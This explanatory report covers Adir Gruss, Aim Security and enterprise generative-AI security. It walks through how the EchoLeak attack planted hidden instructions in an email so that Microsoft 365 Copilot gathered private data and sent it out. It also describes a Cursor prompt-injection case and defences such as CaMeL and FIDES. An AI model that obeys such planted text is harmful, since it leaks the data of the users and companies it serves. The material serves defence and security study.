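# Adir Gruss's public views on securing companies' use of generative AI

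## Who is Adir Gruss, and what has he said in public?

Adir Gruss is an Israeli security researcher who co-founded Aim Security, a Tel Aviv company that sold software for controlling how businesses use generative AI. He was its chief technology officer, and his co-founder Matan Getz was chief executive. Aim launched publicly in January 2024, and Cato Networks, a larger Israeli security company, bought it in September 2025. A few months before the sale, Aim's researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email. Gruss explained the flaw to the press, and most of his public statements date from the week of the disclosure.

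Aim advised companies to let their staff use AI tools with controls instead of banning them. The wording of that advice is usually Getz's or the company's. Gruss himself has said little on record, so it matters throughout this report who said what.

### Unit 8200 and Laminar

Accounts of Gruss's early career come from short profiles and from his business partner. The Org's *Adir G*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists him at the Open University of Israel from 2008 to 2013. It also lists army posts as a security researcher and team leader, a product manager, and the director of a research and development department. A security researcher examines software to find its weaknesses before an attacker does.

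Getz told FinSMEs, a site that covers start-up funding, that both founders had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, whose veterans have started many of the country's security companies. He said Gruss had commanded the army's "most elite cybersecurity course". Getz also called him an award-winning researcher, as does ICON's *Aim*, a short profile from a Silicon Valley network for Israeli founders, but neither names the award.

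Getz alone was probably responsible for the large defensive AI project at the unit that SecurityWeek's *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps* credits to both founders. He told FinSMEs that he had built it, and his Dark Reading author biography, *Matan Getz*, gives the same account. It is unclear what part Gruss played, if any.

After the army, Gruss became field chief technology officer at Laminar, a start-up that protected sensitive data companies keep in public clouds. It was a customer-facing job that, according to The Org, included work on solution engineering, sales strategy and product strategy. Laminar's product was data security posture management software, which searches a company's cloud storage for sensitive data, then checks who can reach it and how well the company protects it. Getz credited Gruss with pioneering that market, which is generous,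 since he did not start the company. Amit Shaked and Oran Avraham founded it, according to Globes' *Rubrik buys Israeli data security co Laminar for $250m*, which covered the American firm Rubrik's agreement to buy Laminar.

The Laminar job is relevant to what came next because Laminar's business was tracking who can reach which data, which a company also has to consider when it connects its files to an AI tool. Getz told FinSMEs that connecting internal data to language models "flattens existing authorization models", meaning that distinctions between who may see what tend to disappear.

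### Aim from founding to sale

Sources disagree about when Aim was founded. Cato Networks (2025), announcing the purchase, gave 2022, as did Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025) and the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Aim Security*, which adds that the firm used to be called Haka Security. SecurityWeek gave 2023. Around the launch in January 2024, Getz told FinSMEs that the company was less than a year old, which also points to 2023. But in *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!*, Getz (2025) recalled that the first software engineers had arrived in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If engineers were already at work by then, 2022 is the better date for the start of the business. The 2023 date may reflect a later formality such as registration, but that is a guess.

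The founders were preparing the launch when war broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023. Schreiber (2024) wrote in *Ushering in the Next Revolution* that almost the whole company, including both founders, reported for reserve duty while keeping the start-up going. Ofer Schreiber was writing for YL Ventures, the venture capital firm that led Aim's first funding round. His post of 31 January 2024 introduced the company to the public, with $10 million in seed money. Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cloud security company Wiz, also invested. Aim already had customers in regulated industries, including the lender Finance of America and the health company Cerebral.

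A second round of $18 million, led by Canaan Partners, followed in June 2024 and brought the total to $28 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) confirms the date. Lennon's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security* mistakenly dates the round to June 2025.

Cato Networks described three products that Aim was selling by 2025. The first found and monitored employees' use of public AI tools, including tools their employer had not approved. The second was a firewall that checked traffic to and from a customer's own AI applications. The third scanned models and agents for weaknesses while developers were building them.

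Cato, which sells networking and security together as one cloud service, known as SASE (secure access service edge), announced the purchase on 3 September 2025. It was Cato's first acquisition, and the company did not disclose the price. CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million* gave an estimate of $300 million to $350 million in cash and shares, while Globes cited the data firm PitchBook's estimate of $375 million. Even the lowest figure is more than ten times what investors had put into Aim. The two outlets also differ on the size of Aim's staff, at about 30 and 40 people. CTech named Getz and Gruss among the biggest beneficiaries and reported, citing unnamed sources, that Akamai and Check Point had also competed to buy Aim.

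There is no public record of what Gruss has done since the sale, though he may well work at Cato. In his post about the sale, Getz said that the entire Aim team would move to Cato and that he would lead AI security there, reporting to its chief executive, Shlomo Kramer. He did not mention a role for Gruss, who appears only in a photo caption, as "Adir Gross", with his old title. In March 2026 Cato Networks (2026) relaunched Aim's technology as Cato AI Security and quoted Getz as vice president of AI security. When Cato launched a program in October 2026 that looks for unapproved AI tools on employees' computers, Sencicle (2026), in *Cato Networks launches endpoint client*, quoted Ofir Agasi, the chief product officer. Another researcher, Simonovich (2026), published *ReLeak*, the follow-up to EchoLeak, on 3 December. It describes three more ways of getting data out of Copilot. ICON still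 lists Gruss as Aim's chief technology officer, beside a note that Cato has bought the firm.

### The basic terms, in one office

An example can explain most of the terms that Gruss, Getz and their critics use. Suppose Noa works in purchasing at a company of 300 people. A supplier has written to her about an unpaid invoice, and she asks the company's AI assistant to summarize the dispute. An AI assistant is a chat tool, built on a language model, that answers requests, sometimes using company files. This one searches her mailbox and the shared folders and writes her a one-paragraph summary.

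If the company also lets the software send the reply or mark the invoice as paid, Noa is working with an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes actions. Journalists do not always distinguish between "assistant" and "agent". Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, uses both words for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ordinarily does an assistant's work of finding documents and drafting suggestions.

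Permissions are the rules that set which data a person or program may read and which actions it may take. Noa's assistant works with her permissions, so it can open whatever she can. Two years ago, someone in human resources saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. Leaving files open to more employees than need them is called oversharing. No one in purchasing found the spreadsheet, because no one knew where to look. But the assistant searches everything Noa can open, so if she asks what a senior buyer earns, it may answer from that file. This can happen without Noa breaking a rule or an attacker being involved.

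Prompt injection does involve an attacker. Say the supplier's email is a fake, and a line at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, tells any AI system to look up the lowest price a rival has offered and put it in the reply. Noa cannot see the line, but the model receives her request and the email together as text, and may follow the line as if she had typed it. EchoLeak also used planted instructions. In some attacks the victim does not even have to open the message. The United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* begins with such a case. "Prompt injection" has a second common use, and SecurityWeek has applied it to people who word their own requests to a chatbot to get around its limits.

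Now suppose Noa finds the company's assistant slow and pastes the supplier's contract into a free chatbot, using her personal account. Security staff call this shadow AI, or unsanctioned AI use, which means employees using AI tools that their company has not approved or cannot see. The company may already own data loss prevention (DLP) software, an older kind of product that looks for sensitive data leaving the company, often by matching patterns. The software would probably stop a payment card number, which has a recognisable pattern, but a discount that Noa describes in her own words has no such pattern.

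A guardrail checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block or change them. One guardrail might remove the hidden line from the fake email before the model reads it. Another might hold the agent's reply until Noa approves it. Guardrails vary widely in quality, and SecurityWeek cited studies in which filters that companies had built for themselves were unlikely to stop misuse.

### Who said what

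Gruss's published words consist of one long interview and one short statement. Sharon Goldman's interview with him appeared in Fortune on 11 June 2025, the day Aim made EchoLeak public. In the statement, published in teiss' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Hackers Steal Data*, he says only that attackers could have taken a company's most sensitive information from Copilot without any action by the user. Other coverage makes the record look larger by repeating his remarks. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, for instance, repeats what he told Fortune about how long Microsoft took to fix the flaw.

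Searches in English and Hebrew, under both "Gruss" and "Gross" (a spelling used in Getz's post and by CTech), found no podcast, no interview in Hebrew, no article from his time at Laminar and no article signed by him. There may be recorded talks or webinars, which are harder to search.

In the Fortune interview, Gruss talks about attacks on AI agents and how builders might prevent them. He does not discuss whether a company should ban chatbots, or what to do about someone in Noa's position who pastes a contract into one. On those subjects, the closest thing to his view is what Getz said on behalf of both. When FinSMEs asked Getz about his background, he began his answer with "Adir and I." He said companies had been choosing between generative AI at the expense of security and restrictions at the expense of productivity, and that "we" had built a way out. In the post on the sale, Getz wrote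 that customers' difficulties had convinced "my co-founder and me" that a fundamental shift was under way, and in the same sentence he dismissed DLP as outdated.

Gruss ran Aim's technology, so he probably agreed with all of this. But the emphasis is Getz's, and Getz was speaking as chief executive, once just after raising money and once on the day he announced the company's sale. His statements are good evidence of Aim's position, but weaker evidence of how Gruss would describe it or what reservations he might have.

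Aim's technical research also appears under other people's names. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's own account of the flaw. In it, Itay Ravia credits the discovery to Aim Labs, the research team. Gruss told Goldman that he had worked on it alongside his fellow researchers, so the finding is partly his, but the detailed write-up is Ravia's. Other Aim Security pages are unsigned, such as *The AI Security Team*, which includes the line "AI makes business better, and Aim makes AI secure".

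As that slogan suggests, Aim sold the remedy it recommended. Schreiber's firm had invested in Aim, and the two customers who praised the product beneath Getz's interview with FinSMEs had already bought it. These interests don't make the claims false, but they affect how much outside support each claim needs. The claim about EchoLeak has that support, because Microsoft acknowledged the flaw, thanked Aim for reporting it and fixed it, while telling Goldman that no customer had been affected. Getz also claimed that established security products lack what generative AI requires, which was the reason to buy from Aim, but he offered no test or comparison to support this in either the interview or the post.

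## Why did Aim advise companies to secure AI assistants instead of banning them?

Aim gave companies two reasons not to ban AI tools. Getz argued that companies would lose the tools' productivity benefits by banning them, and Julia Kraut, who wrote for Aim's blog, argued that employees would get around a ban anyway. Neither argument comes from Gruss directly. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that many employees do use AI tools without approval, but it also suggests that an explicit ban reduces use more than Kraut's argument implies.

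### How data leaks through AI tools

Company data leaks most directly when an employee pastes confidential text into a public chatbot. The text goes to the provider's servers, and the company loses control of it as soon as the employee presses send. IBM warned in *Does your business have an AI blind spot?* that most public models train on recorded chats, so the information could later resurface in an answer to a stranger. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

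Approved tools can also receive data they shouldn't. *Don’t stop a speeding train* (Kraut, 2024) gives the example of an employee at a financial company who types a customer's bank details into the company's own assistant to look up the account.

Aim's second concern was tools that the security team doesn't know about. At the launch, Aim told SecurityWeek that security staff were chasing these tools, trying to work out each one's risks and whether it trained on the data it received. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists the usual places where such AI goes unnoticed: consumer tools, personal accounts and AI features inside software that a company already uses. When Noa pastes the supplier's contract into her personal chatbot account, her employer has no record of it and so can't ask for the text to be deleted or warn the supplier. An AI feature that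 arrives in an update to approved software may be even harder to notice, because nobody at the company chose to adopt it.

The third risk comes from assistants that a company has installed itself. Aim Security named excessive permissions, sharing links and mislabelled files as the dangers in *Navigating the Minefield of Enterprise GenAI Adoption*, a 2024 post about Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also wrote that such tools can "easily grant unauthorized access" to sensitive information, which is misleading because the access is authorized, even though nobody intended it. Copilot works from what the user already has permission to open, as Minasyan (2025) explained for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*.

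### The salary spreadsheet

Suppose, for example, that the person in human resources at Noa's company kept the salary spreadsheet on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and gave access to the built-in group "everyone except external users" because that was quicker than naming five managers.

When Noa asks about senior buyers' pay, Copilot finds the relevant rows and passes them to the model, which writes an answer that includes the figure. The company's systems treat this as an employee reading a file she is allowed to read.

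Removing the group from the folder's permissions solves the problem whether people use Copilot or browse the folder by hand. Banning Copilot makes the file hard to find, as it was before, but the whole staff can still open it.

For that reason, some IT specialists reply that oversharing isn't an AI problem. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues this using a similar case, in which a finance analyst comes across a payroll bonus spreadsheet, and calls it a mistake to treat the clean-up as an AI governance project. The article cites research by Concentric AI, a data security vendor, that found 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 account open to too many people. Minasyan likewise blames configuration, such as sites open to the whole organisation and folders whose permissions don't match their site's. Microsoft has an obvious interest in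 that explanation, since it blames the customer.

The reply is right about the cause, but it doesn't remove the risk Aim described. The file had been poorly protected by being hard to find, and Copilot ended that protection, as Petri concedes. The reply does weaken the case for buying a new product, because Copilot comes with Microsoft tools for finding overshared files. One of them is a data security posture management tool, like Laminar's software. By default it checks a company's 100 most active SharePoint sites every week, so it could easily miss a salary file on a less active site unless an administrator ordered a wider search.

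### Aim's three steps for Copilot

Aim's post recommended three steps. Before deployment, a company should have outsiders attack its setup by trying to open sensitive files and writing malicious prompts. Once staff are using Copilot, the company should continuously audit their prompts and Copilot's responses for sensitive data and policy breaches. It should also measure how well its security is working, because Aim had found that security chiefs often couldn't answer "How am I doing?"

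Aim promoted its own product at every step. It offered to scan the files, its platform sent the alerts, and its customers could compare their performance with their peers'. The post ends with an offer of a free Copilot assessment. Assessment and monitoring are good advice whoever does the work, and Microsoft recommends versions of both with its own tools. The advice on metrics did more to sell the product than to reduce the risk, since Noa's employer could score well against other companies while the salary file was still open. Aim observed that the industry had no benchmarks and offered its own, which a company could hardly get without a vendor that had many customers.

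Aim named excessive permissions first among the dangers, but its three steps don't include correcting them, which would be the most useful step.

### The argument against bans

Getz (2024) gave the fullest account of the founders' position in *Introducing Aim*, a post now dated 23 October 2024 that describes the launch in January. He wrote that he and Gruss had seen security professionals give generative AI a mixed reception and had become worried that companies would obstruct or restrict it. They found the thought of fear or risk aversion holding the technology back "unbearable". Getz wanted security teams, even in the most heavily regulated industries, to lead AI adoption instead of restricting it.

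Getz (2024) announced Aim's second funding round in June 2024 in *With AI, the Future of Business Growth and Efficiency*, and again presented the choice as between blocking AI and putting the organisation at risk. This leaves out some ordinary options in between. For example, a company can approve one chatbot under a business contract and block the others without buying anything from Aim.

Getz gave similar advice in a 2024 commentary for Dark Reading, *3 Tips for Becoming the Champion of Your Organization’s AI Committee*. He told security chiefs to first take an inventory of the AI tools already in use, including unsanctioned ones, and then introduce AI in phases, perhaps starting with a business chatbot that has no connection to company data. He thought security staff were suited to leading this because they would hold the data on who used which tool and would have to enforce the company's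 policy. He also warned them not to approve policies they couldn't realistically enforce, which is a good argument against banning AI tools when the company can't enforce the ban.

Kraut made a more practical argument, calling blocking "unsustainable" because employees would "inevitably" find ways to use public tools such as ChatGPT. This is in tension with Getz's point about productivity. If employees ignore a ban, the company takes on a hidden risk but keeps much of the productivity benefit. It loses the full benefit only if employees obey, in which case its data is safer.

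Aim's alternative also involved a fair amount of blocking. Drew Robertson, security chief at Finance of America, said in Getz's June post that AI had become acceptable there "as long as we ensure that everything runs through Aim's platform". Taken literally, this condition forbids every AI tool outside the platform. Aim Security's product page *Secure AI Use* describes redirecting employees to a gateway run by the company and removing sensitive data from their prompts.

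Aim Security, the seller, wrote and published *MIO Partners uses Aim to understand and embrace AI adoption*, which gives the view of another customer, a New York financial firm with 280 employees. According to Aim, blocking AI "was not an option" because the business wanted the freedom to innovate. Israel Bryski, MIO's security chief, was more measured. He described working out which tools the firm could use without putting its data at risk, and praised Aim for showing him how staff used AI. The account explains why one firm bought the product, but it gives no figures for leaks or time saved, so it can't show that the approach works better than a ban.

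Other security vendors were making the same case. In *Everyone's using AI at work. Here's how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025), Brooke Johnson of the software company Ivanti worried that bans teach employees to hide their AI use better. Ivanti had found that nearly a third of people using generative AI at work hid it completely from management. Jacob DePriest, security chief at 1Password, described the opposite problem in the same article, saying the wording of his company's AI policy had made many employees overly cautious.

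### What happens when employers ban AI

Unsanctioned use of AI is common, although companies with a commercial interest paid for most of the surveys. The largest is a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

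BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, paid for a survey of 2,000 British and American employees in November 2025, according to Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*. It found that 49% used tools their employer had not approved, as IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reported. PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations, found in April 2026 that two-thirds of the 1,250 employees it surveyed outside IT had used AI tools they believed company policy didn't allow, according to TechInformed's *Shadow AI at work*. Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and found that between a fifth and a third worked outside the IT department's control, as Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reported.

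These figures don't show that bans fail, because most unapproved use probably doesn't break a ban. The security news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed Americans in August 2025, and 59% said they used unapproved tools. But 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use, according to MarketingProfs. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, so in many companies the people who might enforce a ban are using the tools themselves.

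The best evidence on actual bans comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 office and teaching occupations in late 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, with funding from two University of Chicago centres. Only about 6%, or roughly 1,500 people, said their employer prohibited chatbots. Workers under a ban used chatbots at about a third of the baseline rate. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, 47% of workers had used them for work, so if that is the baseline, about 16% of workers under a ban had done so. Men were still more likely than women to use chatbots under bans, and the gap largely remained.

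The employers that banned chatbots were not a random sample, and their staff may have had less use for chatbots anyway. Some workers may have hidden their use, while others may have tried a chatbot before the ban. Even so, a drop of two-thirds is hard to reconcile with the idea that employees will inevitably get around a ban.

In other surveys too, a minority defied bans or said they would. Security Magazine's *28% of Employees Would Use AI at Work Even if Banned* (2025) reports that 28% of employees surveyed by the accounting firm EisnerAmper said they would use AI at work even if their employer banned it. The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI* reports on a survey of Americans aged 18 to 28 by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and University of Pennsylvania researchers, in which 16% of recent chatbot users had used one when "specifically told not to". Some of those instructions may have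 come from teachers rather than employers.

Even a rate of 16% means that nearly 50 people in an office of 300 are using tools the security team can't see, and any one of them could leak a contract. Some employees also have strong reasons to break a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes eight people whose employers disallowed generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it secretly, and participants said they were unwilling to give up the productivity it gave them.

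IBM's 2025 study of data breaches covered 600 organisations, 20% of which had suffered a breach linked to unsanctioned AI, according to ITPro's *Could years of AI conversations be your biggest security blind spot?*. Organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. IBM, which sells security products, studied only organisations that had already had a breach, so 20% is not the risk for an ordinary company. None of this research compares leaks at companies that banned AI with leaks at companies that allowed it under controls, and Aim's advice depends on that comparison.

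### When a ban is reasonable

Humlum and Vestergaard found that the remaining bans were concentrated in work involving sensitive data, such as financial advice, or demanding high factual accuracy, such as law. Financial advisers who used chatbots saved only about 2% of their working hours and legal professionals 2% to 3%, compared with nearly 7% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged use. A bank that banned chatbots in 2024 was therefore giving up less than Getz suggested. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so a company that bans them now probably gives up more.

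A ban on personal accounts makes more sense if the company offers something in their place. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 41% of workers in the Danish data used chatbots where employers took no active steps, compared with 93% where employers combined encouragement, company chatbots and training. This shows that employees will use tools their employer supplies, but not that they stop using their own. Journal of Accountancy reports that approved tools often don't meet employees' needs.

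A company can block Copilot from some of its data instead of banning the assistant entirely. Petri advises keeping Copilot out of the human resources, finance and legal sites while IT staff correct the permissions, and Microsoft provides a setting for this. Microsoft also suggests a pilot in which a small group of employees uses Copilot on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. Either precaution would probably have kept the salary spreadsheet out of Noa's answer.

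## Why does Gruss think AI agents are dangerous for companies?

Gruss mainly worries that AI agents can't reliably tell their user's instructions from text written by others. Anyone who can get an agent to read their text may therefore be able to control it. He explained this to Goldman in the June 2025 Fortune interview, using EchoLeak as an example. Later research supports his explanation, and a British government specialist thinks the problem may be harder to fix than Gruss suggested. Gruss also said that large companies were terrified of using agents, which was an exaggeration even then.

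### EchoLeak and the five-month fix

Gruss and his fellow researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot. They wanted to find an AI equivalent of the "zero-click" attacks on mobile phones, which need no action from the victim, and to develop guardrails against whatever they found.

They found the flaw in January 2025. An attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email and follows the instructions, gathering private data that can then leave the company. It also hides where the instructions came from, so the employee can't trace what happened. According to *EchoLeak*, Aim Security's Q&A page about the flaw, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, which is the material available to the model when it writes an answer. That included the user's chat history and any company files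 Copilot had fetched.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, and Gruss said the company's security staff called it "super groundbreaking". Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and the whole process took five months. Gruss considered that very slow, partly because the flaw was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing, and hoped that other vendors with similar flaws would "wake up".

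Microsoft told Goldman that none of its customers had been affected or needed to do anything. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft had also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Aim did not dispute this, but said Copilot's default settings had very likely left organisations using it at risk until the fix. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack was possible, but not of how often similar attacks succeed against real companies.

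### From one "thought process" to every agent

According to Gruss, AI agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", which he called "the basic design flaw that makes them vulnerable". An agent can therefore treat a line hidden in the supplier's email as Noa's own request. Gruss compared an agent like this to a person "that does everything he reads", who would be very easy to manipulate.

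So whoever writes the data can steer the agent. Noa's employer can train her to distrust strange emails, but that doesn't help if the agent reads one and acts on it before she sees it.

The damage depends on the agent's permissions. Gruss didn't say this explicitly in the interview, though he mentioned earlier research in which Aim had used coding agents to run malicious code on developers' machines. His colleagues were more explicit that summer, when they disclosed a flaw in Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. According to CyberScoop's *Cursor’s AI coding agent morphed ‘into local shell’ with one-line prompt attack*, an attacker could plant text in material that Cursor fetched from another service and make it run commands with the developer's privileges.

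In Noa's office, a line planted by an attacker could make an assistant write a misleading summary or, as in EchoLeak, leak data by a route its makers didn't intend. If the software can send emails, the attacker may get a rival's price in the reply, and if it can also approve payments, the attacker may get money.

Gruss concluded that the danger went well beyond Copilot. He was most concerned that EchoLeak could apply to other agents, and named Salesforce's Agentforce and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications. He gave Goldman no example of a successful attack on either, but the Cursor attack came through an MCP connection. Cursor had a fix ready a day after Aim reported the flaw, but Aim's researchers called the pattern "intrinsic" to agents and expected it to return. Simonovich's *ReLeak* later showed that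 it had returned in Copilot.

### A new name for a known kind of attack

Aim called the flaw behind EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", which Goldman defined as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorised or intended to handle. "Intended" is more accurate than "authorised" here, because Copilot already had permission to open the employee's files. United Nations University's definition is clearer on this point because it describes untrusted outside material, such as an email, manipulating the AI into retrieving privileged data and sending it out.

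Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", saw no need for a new name. His *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), published on the day of the disclosure, called the attack an extended variant of one he had already seen in a dozen products. Five days later, his *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) listed earlier cases in products including Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. Information Security Buzz also placed EchoLeak within existing categories, from the security non-profit OWASP, but reported Aim's view that the industry's terms weren't precise enough.

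Willison is right about the kind of attack. Aim's claim to novelty was fairly narrow. It said that earlier attacks either required the user to direct a chatbot to malicious material or let the attacker take only limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction. That makes EchoLeak a more serious case of prompt injection. The new term has some use because it names the result (private data reaching an outsider) rather than the method. It was also useful for selling Aim's product, since Aim's page warned that existing public guardrails did not stop scope violations and then offered a guardrail that did.

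### The comparison with the 1990s

Gruss told Goldman that agents were repeating a basic problem that had caused "20, 30 years of suffering and vulnerability". Aim's researchers compared it to software flaws of the 1990s, though the article doesn't name any. The closest match is probably SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website lets visitors search for a customer by name and pastes whatever they type into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will run it. The database treats data as an instruction, as agents do in Gruss's account.

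David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examined this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) and agreed that the history could repeat itself. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had defences. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer designs. Max Corbridge, who runs the security firm Secure Agentics, made a similar comparison between agents and the early web in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026).

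But prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection was. Developers stopped SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the text could never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received. David C therefore thought that prompt injection might never be fully fixed, and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it could lead developers to expect a complete fix.

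He advised assuming that an attacker can confuse the model, and limiting what the system can do when that happens. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. This is more pessimistic than Gruss's view that a fundamental redesign could provide a long-term fix.

### Permissions and the "lethal trifecta"

David C suggested judging an agent by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. He also liked the rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under that rule, Noa's agent couldn't look up a rival's price after reading the supplier's email, because the supplier isn't allowed to see that price.

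Aim was discussing agents' permissions before it found EchoLeak. On a panel in November 2024, published as the World Economic Forum's *Defending the Digital Mind* (2024), Getz said companies often make the mistake of letting an agent inherit all the permissions of the employee who created it. He doubted that this was right for an agent running autonomously and at scale. Almost two years later, Michael Scott, security chief at the software company Immuta, gave the same advice in *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (Zorz, 2026), arguing that companies should trust agents less than the people using them. He also asked whether an agent's permissions end when its work is finished.

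Steve Coplan, who worked in product marketing at Aim, gave the company's fullest account of the risk in *Agents of Change*, published in August 2025. Coplan (2025) wrote that companies adopting AI had at first worried mainly about data leaks and the misuse of public chatbots. He said agents were different because they could act, for example by running code or changing a database, and that MCP extended their reach into other systems with "default open-ended permissions".

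Coplan named three properties that together make an agent exploitable: access to internal data, exposure to untrusted data and the ability to communicate externally. He wrote that "we" call this the lethal trifecta, but Willison coined the phrase in June. An agent that answers Noa's suppliers has all three properties, since it can open price files, read outsiders' emails and send replies. If it can't send anything out, a planted line can no longer make it send the price to the attacker, but Noa has to send the reply herself. Coplan acknowledged the difficulty, writing that most agents need all three properties to be effective.

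The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can do other damage without having all three properties. One of Coplan's own examples was a hacker who planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. An agent can delete files without reading secrets or contacting an outsider. Coplan also drew too sharp a line between agents and older tools. EchoLeak was an attack on a system that answers questions from company files, and he thought existing security methods could manage the risks of such systems.

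Aim's move from chat tools to agents is well documented. Its 2024 posts were mostly about employees' chatbots and Copilot, Getz was discussing agents by November 2024, and Coplan presented them as a new era in summer 2025. Gruss was already talking about agents in his one long interview, but there are no earlier statements to compare it with. He may have been interested in them for longer, given the research on coding agents that he mentioned to Goldman.

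### What a redesign would cost

Gruss saw two possible remedies, "ad hoc controls" or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. He said the separation might happen inside the models, or the applications beneath agents could impose mandatory guardrails. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich had already published one such design, CaMeL, in March 2025, three months before the interview.

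CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose Noa asks her agent to summarize the supplier's latest email and send the summary to her manager. The first model receives only her request, and writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarized, and sends the result to the manager. The second model reads the email and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which data came from outside. A hidden line in the email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step that looks up a rival's price, because the first model wrote the program without access to the email.

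In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when a lead agent delegates tasks to specialist agents. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction. The researchers, one of whom had helped design CaMeL, then built a version that also kept instructions and data apart between agents, which stopped every attack in the test.

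The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

CaMeL's advantage is that it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. That may not seem worth its drawbacks to a company using one of the best models, since most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warned against relying too much on the GPT-5.5 result, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large trial.

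Microsoft's own researchers had designed something similar, called FIDES, which labels data by how trustworthy it is and uses the labels to block risky actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reported that FIDES cut successful attacks in their test from 152 to zero. With GPT-4o, an agent completed 70% to 99% of tasks without FIDES and 41% to 59% with it, depending on the kind of work. The gap was smaller with a stronger model.

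Even with better models, defenses like FIDES will probably still block some useful tasks. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES failed many banking tasks because they involved reading a file and following its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Noa might reasonably ask her agent to follow a supplier's instructions for returning faulty goods, but the agent can do that only if someone first decides that this supplier's text is safe to obey.

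### Were large companies "terrified"?

Gruss told Goldman that "every Fortune 500 I know is terrified of getting agents to production", meaning into everyday use. He said that most organisations were "just experimenting" and that flaws like EchoLeak were preventing innovation.

KPMG regularly surveys American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The share that had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% in the second, when Gruss gave his interview, according to CIO Dive. It passed 40% in the third quarter, but KPMG (2026) gave only 26% for the fourth. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports 55% and 53% for the first two quarters of 2026. Swings this large suggest that the survey is imprecise, and its samples are small (204 people in the latest round). Still, roughly a third of large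 companies were apparently using agents when Gruss said they were all terrified, and about half were a year later.

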